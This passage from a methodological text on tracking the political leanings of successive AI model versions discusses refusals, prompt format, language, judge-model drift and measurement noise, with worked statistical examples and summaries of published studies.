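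Suppose version D follows B and again holds all of A's stances, but refuses 30 right-wing items instead of 30 left-wing ones. Its mean is −0.71. B and D both answer 70 percent of the items, so there is nothing to trim, and the Lee bounds shrink to a single figure, a shift of −0.86. This figure is wrong, since the change is zero on the 40 items that both versions answer. To guard against this error, researchers can count the items that only the new version answers, and they should not use Lee bounds if there are more than a few.

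### Refusal as an outcome: Timoneda's audit

Timoneda's political audit is the most thorough to treat refusal as a result in its own right. It covers six systems: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, and open-weight models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. Timoneda preregistered the systems, topics, scripts, scoring rules and main analyses in July 2026, before collecting any data.

The experiment used 7,500 scripted conversations about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and, as a harmless control, pineapple on pizza. In most, the user first revealed a randomly assigned view over seven messages. A strongly conservative user, for instance, said abortion was murder. The user then asked a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a straight answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored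 it from 0 to 10. On abortion, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases, so higher scores are further left, the reverse of the scale in the worked examples.

The judges agreed on 93.9 percent of the labels, and the stance analyses leave out the rest. Dropping disputed answers is a form of selection, but the main results also hold using each judge's labels alone, with nothing left out.

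On abortion, GPT-5.5 refused 7 percent of the time, and the other five systems refused between 76 and 100 percent. Google's Gemma never took a position. Claude took one in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. If a survey scored every refusal as a 5, both models would look centrist, although only Gemma treated all users alike.

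Scoring refusals at the midpoint can also create a difference. On climate change, Gemma refused mainly users who were skeptical of the science. Its score rose by 0.20 points for each step in the user's view from strong skepticism to strong acceptance when only answers that took a position were counted, but by 0.69 points when refusals were included and scored at 5, the midpoint.

Timoneda checked the results with both kinds of bounds, though the Lee bounds were added to the plan later. On abortion, DeepSeek took a position in 26 percent of its answers to strongly liberal users and 16 percent of those to strongly conservative ones. The worst-case range for the difference between the two groups was −6.3 to +9.5, which is too wide to show even which group had the higher value. The Lee bounds were 7.8 to 8.4, which would make DeepSeek extremely accommodating. But this narrower range is valid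 only if DeepSeek would answer a liberal user whenever it would answer a conservative one. Timoneda's evidence for this is the difference in refusal rates, which can't rule out cases where DeepSeek would answer a conservative user but not a liberal one.

#### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

The same scripts allowed a comparison of two versions of Grok on abortion. Timoneda had saved 250 conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 and set them against 250 with Grok 4.3 from July. With refusals scored at 5, the averages were 5.10 and 4.72, a small difference. The details look very different:

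| User | Grok 3: took a position | Grok 3: mean | Grok 4.3: took a position | Grok 4.3: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 mostly answered liberals, and it agreed with strong liberals. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives far more often and no longer agreed with strong liberals. The average for answers that took a position fell from 5.74 to 3.58, more than five times the drop in the headline figure.

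Roughly 0.9 points of that 2.2-point fall come from a change in which users got an answer, and 1.3 from changes in the answers themselves. This estimate is based on a calculation that Grok 4.3 would have averaged about 4.45 if it had answered the same mix of users as Grok 3. Not all the answers became more conservative, since moderate conservatives got less restrictive ones than before.

The change is clearest for strongly liberal users. Grok 3 gave them 34 answers that took a position, and Grok 4.3 gave them 44. Even if Grok 4.3's ten extra answers had all scored 0, its other 34 would have averaged 5.7, far below Grok 3's 9.24. This calculation relies on the same one-way assumption as the Lee bounds, but the gap is large enough that some exceptions to the assumption would not erase it.

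The comparison is weaker than the main experiment. Timoneda did not preregister the Grok 3 data, and GPT-5.5 alone judged the answers from both versions. The Grok 3 data lack conversations in which the user revealed no views. Some averages are based on very few answers, such as the two Grok 3 gave to strongly conservative users. xAI no longer offers Grok 3, so nobody can test it further. The data can't show whether xAI intended the change.

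### Modelling avoidance before leaning

Wachter and colleagues asked models how strongly they agreed or disagreed with each of the 105 statements, and let them reply freely. Another model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". It rated only agreement with the statement, not whether the reply was left-wing or right-wing, so its own political leaning was less likely to affect the results. The analysis has a separate first stage for refusals.

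The first stage estimates each model's tendency to avoid answering, and the second places the remaining answers on a left–right scale. The four fine-tuned models served as reference points. They were a liberal and a conservative version each of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3.2 model, and their system prompts told them to reflect liberal or conservative values accordingly.

| Model | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
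|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

*Share of replies coded "prefer not to answer".*

In the second stage, the original models scored between their liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed.

The refusal rates support a narrower conclusion, that GPT-3.5 seldom took sides when it could answer freely. They don't show which way it leaned when it did take sides. Its leaning score is based on about 820 of its 11,025 replies. The second stage uses only those replies, so it can't correct for a model that avoids taking a position whenever its answer would have been left-wing.

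The team calls the result of the first stage an "alignment score", treating avoidance as a sign that safety training has worked. A tracking program should drop that label because people disagree about whether a chatbot ought to answer political questions. The program can report that a new version answers fewer of them without calling this an improvement.

### Refusals that rise and fall

AI Watchman, Dai and colleagues' monitoring system, tracks refusals but not stances. In 2025, it prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. The pages never changed, so any change in refusals had to come from the models, the services around them, the monitoring software or chance.

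Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In the week of 2 September, as Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion medication, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion pages rose from 0 to 20 percent. OpenAI had not announced a policy change in either case. Metaxa and Engler later reported that the refusal rate on abortion pages returned to its earlier level after a week.

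These percentages come from small numbers. The abortion spike consisted of two refused pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the system asked for each page only once per round. When GPT-4.1's abortion refusals also rose, the researchers asked it for several pages another 100 times each. It openly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusal for that page. The extra runs show that GPT-4.1 was refusing these pages consistently by then, but the researchers can't tell when this started because they had no set of 100 runs from before the spike.

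Comparing versions also requires checking why each model refused. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 only 1.2 percent, which fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model refuses less. But GPT-4.1 said the text was too long in about 70 percent of its refusals, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. Excluding those refusals, both models refused roughly 1.2 percent of the pages.

A model's stated reason for refusing is not reliable, so it cannot establish that the two versions treated sensitive topics alike. GPT-4.1 gave length as its reason for not repeating a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it repeated more than 380 longer articles. AI Watchman also identifies refusals by set phrases, and its count leaves out replies that shorten or replace the text without saying so. Dai and colleagues describe such replies as increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5.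 Researchers who rely on a list of phrases from the old version can therefore mistake a change in how a model refuses for a change in how often it refuses. They should read a sample of the new version's replies before they trust the count.

### Forcing an answer or allowing refusal

Requiring models to choose an answer reduces missing data, so every version has a score on nearly the same items. But the survey then records behavior that users may rarely see, and a forced answer may differ from the one a model would give freely (a format effect).

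Offering "prefer not to answer" as an option can distort a survey's engagement rate. After training meant to restore their refusals, the small models in *What the Abstention Option Measures* took such an option whenever it was available. If a new version did the same in a political survey, its engagement rate would fall sharply, though it might still answer the same questions in ordinary conversation.

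The refusal rate depends on both the model version and the question format. On Barmettler's Swiss referenda, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time with a short German format, but only 13 percent when the prompt included the full voter information. Pressing for an answer can have a similarly large effect. In Timoneda's conversations about Catalan independence, DeepSeek took a position in 19 percent of its first answers and in 95 percent after the user pressed once.

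The best compromise is probably to ask twice. The survey first asks each question without requiring a choice, and this answer counts towards the engagement rate and the main stance score. If the model refuses, the survey sends one fixed follow-up in the same conversation, such as "If you had to choose, which option comes closest?", and records that answer in a separate series.

Coppock et al. (2017) use a similar method in surveys of people. They follow up with a sample of nonrespondents and calculate worst-case bounds only for those who still do not respond. Suppose that version B, when pressed, answers −1 on 24 of its 30 refused items and refuses the other six again. Its mean over all 100 items then lies between −0.26 and −0.02, a much narrower range than −0.50 to +0.70. The narrower range is valid only if the pressed answers match the positions B would have expressed without pressure.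 Researchers can check this by sending the same follow-up after some items that the model answered the first time. If those answers often change, the program should rely on the wider range.

### Quantities to report separately

A single average can't describe both what a version says and which questions it answers. For versions A and B, the program would report:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Engagement rate | 100% for A, 70% for B |
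| Refusals by type | Numbers of open refusals and balanced discussions |
| Items answered by both, only A, only B and neither | 70, 30, 0 and 0 |
| A's mean on the items that only A answered | −1.00 |
| Change on items that both answered | 0.00 |
| Worst-case range for the change on all items | −0.30 to +0.90 |
| The same range using the follow-up answers | −0.06 to +0.18 |

The program should also break down the engagement rate by topic and by left-worded and right-worded statements. A version may answer an item in some runs but not others, so the program should set a rule in advance for when an item counts as answered. One option is to require a position in at least half of the runs and to check whether a stricter or looser rule changes the result.

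An accurate headline for this example would be that version B declines 30 questions to which version A gave left-wing answers and takes the same positions as version A on the other 70.

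## Prompt wording, answer format and scoring

Two versions that answer the same items can still get different averages because of how the survey asks. Using one format for both removes only the part of its effect that they share. If listing "strongly agree" first raises both versions' scores by 0.20, the comparison is unaffected. If it raises the old version's score by 0.20 and the new one's by 0.50, the new version appears to have moved 0.30 to the right. In symbols, the difference observed in format $f$ is

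$$D_f = S + (F_{\text{new},f} - F_{\text{old},f}),$$

where $S$ is the change of stance and each $F$ is the effect of the format on one version. Statisticians call the part in brackets an interaction. More runs in the same format measure $D_f$ more precisely but cannot separate its two parts.

Ordinary training can change how prompt wording affects a model's answers. Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets, giving nine versions of each, including the original. They gave these versions the Political Compass test with ten prompt wordings and eight combinations of decoding settings, such as temperature, for a total of 2,693 complete runs. Wording affected the results, but decoding settings had little effect. The effect of wording differed significantly between the original and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Mistral, but not of Falcon 3 or Llama 3. The evidence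 is probably weaker than the significance tests suggest, because runs that differ only in decoding settings are nearly copies of one another.

### Paraphrases

Röttger and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on a single prompt, using models from 2023. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to make the model pick an option, and only three tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompt.

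The researchers then introduced each of the 62 statements with ten nearly identical wordings, for example asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". On the test's scale of −10 to +10, GPT-3.5's economic score was −1.5 with one wording and −3.2 with another. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others, and a small Mistral model did the same with 14.

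Some of these reversals may have occurred when a model was almost evenly split between answers. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a tiny change in wording could reverse such a model's answer. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, which tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, found that lower temperatures reduced random variation but increased sensitivity to the prompt.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that small models sometimes changed their vote on a motion when the prompt was paraphrased, while the larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely did. The models' overall political profiles stayed the same with every wording.

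Ceron and colleagues used stricter tests in their 2024 study of voting advice statements, which included negated and reversed versions as well as paraphrases. An answer counted as stable only if the 95 percent interval from its 30 samples excluded both 45 and 55 percent agreement. Six students answered 50 of the statements and their variants for comparison. The table shows agreement between answers to the original and the changed statement, where 0 is what chance would produce:

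| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully consistent answers | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |

The largest model matched the students on paraphrases but did much worse on negations. Paraphrases are the easier test because a model that agreed with every statement would never contradict itself on them. A tracking program should therefore include some reversed statements in its format checks.

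Ceron and colleagues counted only the statements that passed every test. This works for describing one model but can mislead when comparing two versions, because different statements may pass for each. As with refusals, it is better to compare the versions on the statements that pass for both and report the pass rates separately.

### Option order and labels

Some models favour whichever option comes first, or a particular label such as "A". *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of its samples from systems built on a small Phi-3 model. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 0.80 on a scale from −2 to +2.

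*Navigating the digital spectrum* averages results over four arrangements, which reverse the order of the answers, the order of the labels, both or neither. Without this averaging, a model that always chose the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 0 on the Compass's economic axis and +4.36 on the social one, which looks clearly authoritarian.

Averaging over orders removes the push in one direction but leaves a second problem. Suppose two versions both have a stance of −1.00 on a right-worded item. The old version picks the first option regardless of content in 40 percent of runs, and the new one does so in 10 percent:

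| Option order | Old version | New version | Apparent shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strongly agree" first | +0.20 | −0.70 | −0.90 |
| "Strongly disagree" first | −1.40 | −1.10 | +0.30 |
| Average of both orders | −0.60 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

Using only one order of the answer options gives a false shift between versions, and the two orders give shifts in opposite directions. Averaging the orders is also misleading, because answers based on position cancel to zero and pull the old version's score towards the centre. A new version can therefore appear more left-wing simply because fewer of its answers depend on position. A survey program should report the gap between the scores from the two orders alongside the average, since the gap shows how much position affects the answers. Here it is 1.60 for the old version and 0.40 for the new one.

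In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre of the Compass, but the direction of its individual answers was no more consistent than chance.

### Forced choice, free text and reasoning

Instructions to choose an option also affect versions differently. Röttger and colleagues tried four such instructions, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 picked an option at least 81 percent of the time, while GPT-4 almost never did. Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt included threats. A survey that used one of these prompts to compare GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 would have had almost no GPT-4 answers to compare.

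The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral for free text, such as a blog post, and told them to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when answering multiple-choice questions but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did this on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. The models may tend to agree in multiple-choice questions, to disagree in opinion pieces, or both. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements were to the right, so a survey that switched from multiple choice to free text between waves could have recorded a rightward shift in an unchanged model.

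Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use than multiple-choice answers, which is one reason *Framing the Narrative* collects both. But a survey prompt that requires a clear stance is still unlike most conversations.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, scores changed when models wrote an answer or reasoned before choosing an option, instead of choosing immediately. The comparison between immediate and written answers uses only 12 exactly matched prompts per model, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size. Since some newer models always reason, a tracking program may have to drop the immediate-answer format or keep it as a separate series for the versions that allow it.

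### The dispute over a 30-word limit

A Washington Post test in June 2026 started a public argument about format. The newspaper put about 30 political questions to six models through their APIs (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). In the system prompt, it limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level and told the models not to give "the essay" a title. A reporter then recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

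The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. One critic who reran the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude did get results similar to the Post's, but they changed when the critic relaxed the instructions:

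| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% | 37 |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 17% | 45 |
| Rerun without any system prompt | 34% | 9% | 25 |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% | 16 |

The last row changes both the questions and the format. It leaves out questions on which few Republicans hold the position that the Post had scored as right-leaning, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory.

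The Post gave all six models the same instructions, and Gemini presented both sides within the 30-word limit, so the limit does not force a one-sided answer. The newspaper also asked every question five times and got fairly stable results. Very short answers may be informative too, because they show which argument a model includes when it has little space. But repeating a question in one format cannot show how models would answer in another, and the critic's rerun suggests that the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to longer answers.

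The last column matters most for tracking. The gap between the two models ranged from 25 to 45 points depending on the format, even though the questions were the same. Any of these formats would have worked as a baseline, but a program could not have assumed that the format affected both models equally.

### Language

The language of the survey can change the direction of a trend. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They ran it three times under each of six conditions, one neutral and five in which the model took on an Argentine political identity, and averaged the results. In a follow-up study published in October, Levy Yeyati and colleagues based their main results on a neutral prompt, with four runs each in English, Spanish and French. The table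 shows economic scores from the main analysis of each study, with lower numbers further left:

| Study and language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 |
| April, Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 |
| October, English | −5.65 | −5.68 | −5.71 |
| October, Spanish | −3.53 | −5.75 | −5.81 |
| October, French | −0.87 | −6.62 | −7.43 |

In the April study, GPT-4o scored 0.90 to the right of GPT-3.5 in English but 0.43 to the left of it in Spanish. The two languages did not move in opposite directions with the neutral prompt, so that result may have depended on the political identities. But the October study found an even larger difference between languages. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the economic score barely moved in English but moved 6.56 points to the left in French, almost a third of the scale.

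Translation does not explain much of the difference between languages. When the researchers replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with new machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest differences remained. GPT-3.5 may have answered inconsistently in French, which would pull its score towards the centre. Its answers to the two French translations correlated at 0.83, compared with at least 0.93 for each of the other four models.

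Other studies found smaller effects of language. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that language often shifted scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Weeber et al. (2026), whom Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite as a counterexample, found very few significant differences when they gave six models voting advice statements in five European languages. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the model and questionnaire. A program should therefore keep a separate series for each language and should not report a change measured in English as a change in every language.

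### Giving every version every format

A crossed design gives each version every item in every format. Researchers can then see whether a difference between versions persists when the format changes. Here is an invented example with four formats:

| Format | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, "strongly agree" first | −0.80 | −0.50 | +0.30 |
| Four options, "strongly disagree" first | −0.60 | −0.50 | +0.10 |
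| Free text, direct question | −0.40 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Free text, ordinary user request | −0.45 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.56 | −0.46 | +0.10 |

A study that used only the first format would report a shift of +0.30 to the right. The average over all four is +0.10, and its uncertainty depends on how much the differences vary. Their standard deviation is 0.147, so the standard error of the average is 0.147/√4 = 0.074. With only four formats, a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors either side:

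$$0.10 \pm 3.18 \times 0.074 \approx 0.10 \pm 0.23.$$

The interval runs from −0.13 to +0.33, so the data are compatible with no change, a small move to the left or a larger move to the right. Adding formats would narrow the interval, but adding runs would not help much if the formats really give different results. With 12 formats and the same spread, the interval would be about ±0.09.

This calculation treats the four formats as a sample of the many that researchers could reasonably have used. They are not a random sample, so the interval is a rough guide. If researchers are interested only in these four, the differences between them are a result to report, and the uncertainty comes from the runs and items. The two multiple-choice formats average +0.20 and the two free-text formats average 0.00, which may mean that the new version handles answer options differently. Researchers should publish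 all four rows so that readers can see this difference.

A crossed design need not require more queries. Instead of asking each item 20 times in one format, researchers can ask it five times in each of four formats. They should fix the formats before the first wave and use the same weights in every average, because a change in the mix of formats could itself change the score.

Testing every combination of prompt features soon becomes impractical. *Navigating the digital spectrum* varied eight features, including language, instruction wording and label type, which gave 134,400 combinations when the model was also assigned a political role. It sampled 300 of them using a method that spreads the choices evenly, so each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times. A tracking program can do the same if it draws the sample once and uses it for every version. The sample shows the average effect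 of each feature but not how every pair of features interacts.

### Turning answers into scores

Scoring rules can also favour one version over another. The simplest method is a script that searches each answer for an option's name. If it takes the first match, it would score "I wouldn't say I strongly agree, but I agree" as "strongly agree". Ceron and colleagues used a script that looked for the first label but reversed negated ones such as "not favorable", and they checked samples of the answers by hand.

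A script that worked well on one version can fail on the next. In their October study, Levy Yeyati and colleagues allowed only five tokens per answer and got usable answers to 3,711 of 3,720 requests. With the same limit, a version that began with "Here is my answer" could run out of tokens before answering. Kamal and colleagues discarded 187 of a planned 2,880 tests because some fine-tuned models could not answer every question. Researchers should report the failure rate for each version and format, and read a sample of the failures. If they correct the script, they should rerun it on the stored answers from every version.

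Free-text answers usually need a judge model to classify them, and researchers have to check its labels against those of human coders. Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify answers as agreeing, disagreeing or neither. Two of the researchers labelled 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their labels on 99 percent of Mistral's answers and all of GPT-3.5's. The Post coded its repeated answers with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which matched the reporter's coding 98 percent of the time.

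These figures are reassuring but can hide problems. In Röttger and colleagues' sample, 79 percent of the answers disagreed with the statement, so a judge that always chose "disagree" would have scored 79 percent. Short answers are also easier to classify. The critic of the Post's test used two judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which disagreed mostly about answers written without the word limit. Claude Fable 5 sometimes coded answers as presenting both sides when they mentioned right-leaning arguments but gave them little weight.

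The scoring question matters as much as the choice of judge. In the critic's final set of 95 answers from GPT-5.5, 81 percent included both left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. When asked instead whether an answer favoured one side, the judges rated 73 percent as leaning at least slightly left. A survey that switched from the first question to the second between waves could report a large change even if the answers stayed the same.

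Scoring errors are most harmful when they affect one version more than another. Suppose two versions both give left-wing answers (−1) 80 percent of the time and right-wing answers (+1) 20 percent of the time. If the judge misreads one in ten of the new version's left-wing answers as right-wing, perhaps because they are longer, that version's average rises by 0.8 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.16 even though its political stance hasn't changed. Human coders should therefore check a sample from every version and format, including new answers in each wave. Neither the coders nor the judge should see which version produced an answer.

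### When the judge changes

Developers replace judge models as often as other models, and a newer judge may score the same answers differently. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation on the main set of proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a small test set, but the difference was unclear on the larger one. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score.

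Researchers could not have spotted the failure in the third case by reading Mistral's explanations, which were still specific to each proposal, or by testing it on computer code, where its scores remained useful. A political survey therefore needs to test a new judge on political answers.

Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 judge calls before replacing the judge model. If the new judge is only more lenient or strict, researchers can adjust for the difference. If it ranks answers differently, they should rescore everything, and if it hardly distinguishes between answers, they should not use it. Zhang and Yang formalized the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of their data, although the rules also worked on two later pairs of models. For stance tracking, rescoring is safer even when the new judge is only more lenient or strict, because in Zhang and Yang's data a general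 adjustment corrected the average but removed less than 8 percent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

Freezing the judge means fixing its instructions as well as its weights. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates a hidden change in scoring by keeping the same judge model but telling it to choose the lower score whenever it is unsure. A content filter also stopped the judge from scoring a few answers in that test. The same could happen with political material, so researchers should record the judge's failures separately from the surveyed model's refusals. An open-weight judge run on their own computers is the easiest to freeze, since no provider can retire it or add a filter.

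Even a frozen judge may eventually struggle with the way newer models write. When a program replaces it, the new judge should score all the archived answers as well as the latest ones. Suppose the old judge gave the old version −0.50 and the new judge gives the new version −0.25. If the new judge scores the old version's stored answers at −0.30, the apparent shift of +0.25 splits into two parts:

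$$\underbrace{-0.25-(-0.30)}_{+0.05\ \text{(versions)}} \;+\; \underbrace{-0.30-(-0.50)}_{+0.20\ \text{(judges)}}.$$

Most of the apparent shift came from the new judge. The program should publish the rescored series, keep the old one available and have human coders check the answers that the two judges scored differently.

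## Measuring the noise between two surveys

The noise floor is the difference between two surveys of one model version that use the same snapshot, items, formats and judge. Researchers need to know its size before they can interpret a difference between two versions.

### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of noise is sampling. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises repeating the test even at temperature zero, because rounding errors and silent model updates can still change the answers.

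Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, found that most of the current commercial models tested gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. The study asked seven models, each through two providers' services, whether documents about blood glucose meters met a given requirement. It sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days. Ten of the 14 services changed at least one verdict within a day, and two more changed one only between the days. The chance that two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts ranged from 0 to 14 percent. Even at temperature zero without reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on four prompts through Anthropic's API, but on none through Amazon's service.

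Some of the noise comes from rounding error that depends on how a server batches its requests. Suzuki ran an open-weight Gemma 4 model with software that makes the calculations independent of the batch, and each prompt produced the same output every time. With that feature off and eight programs sending requests at once, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict varied on five.

The current date can also affect a model's answers, and some providers add it to the system prompt without showing the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, gave nine open-weight models the same multiple-choice questions with each date in 2024. Accuracy differed by an average of 2.5 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates, and by up to 6. No date was consistently better, and a date that raised one model's score was no more likely than chance to raise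 another's.

The researchers also gave GPT-5.1 three tests twice a day for a week. The two runs on any given day produced identical scores, but scores on one test varied by up to 4 percent between days. The researchers attribute this to the date, although they could not rule out other overnight changes at OpenAI. Repeating the tests only within a single day would have shown no noise.

Even the time of day may affect a model's answers. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in the model's average score and together moved it by up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suspect that providers save computing power at busy times, but they did not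 test this, and a single physics problem is weak evidence about political answers.

Surveys that put many items into one prompt add another source, the order of the items. Asking one item per conversation avoids it.

The last source of noise is the choice of items. Another set of 120 equally good items would give a somewhat different average change between two versions. Repeating a survey can't reveal this, because both waves contain the same items.

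### Surveying one version twice

To measure the noise floor, researchers run a complete wave twice, on different days and at different hours but with nothing else changed, and subtract one average from the other. They should do this for each model. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models repeat a value-ranking task ten times at temperature zero. The correlation between repeats was 1.000 for Qwen3-32B but only 0.473 for GPT-5.1, so a noise floor measured on one would not have applied to the other.

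The result is easier to interpret next to a prediction. Suppose that a model's score on an item varies between runs with a standard deviation of $s = 0.5$, and that each wave has $n = 120$ items with $K = 10$ runs each. If chance affects every run separately, the standard error of the difference between two waves is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{nK}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25}{120 \times 10}} = 0.020.$$

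About 19 out of 20 repeats should then fall within 0.04 of each other. If two waves of the same snapshot differ by 0.10, something other than ordinary sampling probably caused the difference.

A hidden date is one candidate. Suppose that each new day shifts the model's average answer to each item by a random amount with standard deviation $h$. All the runs on that day share the shift, so more runs can't average it out. With the runs spread evenly over $T$ days, the standard error becomes

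$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\left(\frac{h^2}{T} + \frac{s^2}{K}\right)}.$$

If $h$ is 0.3 and each wave takes one day, this gives 0.044, more than twice the estimate from a same-day repeat. Spreading the same ten runs over five days lowers it to 0.027. Surveying both versions on the same days probably won't cancel the effect, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that dates affect different models differently. If busy hours push all the items in the same direction, adding items won't reduce the effect, so the runs have to be spread over more days and more varied hours.

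A single repeat gives only a rough estimate of the noise, since two waves may agree closely by chance. Researchers can improve the estimate by surveying one unchanged version twice in every wave. That version should be a commercial model, because an open-weight model run on their own computer won't show the variation that commercial services add.

### The paired comparison

Comparing two versions adds one more kind of variation, because a new version may move by different amounts on different items. For item $i$, let $\delta_i$ be the true change, meaning the difference between the averages the two versions would reach after endless runs. The observed change is

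$$D_i = \delta_i + e_{\text{new},i} - e_{\text{old},i},$$

where each $e$ is the chance error in an average of $K$ runs and has variance $s^2/K$. If the true changes vary between items with standard deviation $d$, then each $D_i$ has variance $d^2 + 2s^2/K$. The average over $n$ independent items has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d^2 + 2s^2/K}{n}}.$$

This is a special case of a formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived for comparing any two models on the same questions. With $n = 120$, $K = 10$, $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0.6$, it gives

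$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 + 0.05}{120}} = 0.058.$$

Researchers can calculate the standard error of the average difference without knowing $d$ or $s$. They subtract the old version's average from the new one's on each item, take the standard deviation of the 120 differences (here 0.64), and divide it by the square root of 120.

The subtraction has to be done item by item. Models give left-wing answers to some items and right-wing answers to others, and this spread is usually much larger than any change between versions. If each version's true item scores have a standard deviation of 1.0, treating the two waves as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 0.13. Pairing the items removes the spread that the versions share, which cuts the standard error by more than half. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it requires no extra data.

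More runs help much less after the first few:

| Runs per item and version | Standard error | Standard error for these 120 items alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 requires ten times as many answers but lowers the standard error in the middle column only from 0.058 to 0.055. Adding items would be better. Asking 240 items five times each takes the same 1,200 answers per version as asking 120 items ten times, and lowers the standard error to 0.044.

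Later studies seem to disagree about how much repetition helps. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems five times each. They calculated that even unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error by only 14 percent for the typical model and 23 percent at most. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that averaging several runs often helps a lot. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging lowered the smallest difference a paired test could detect from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

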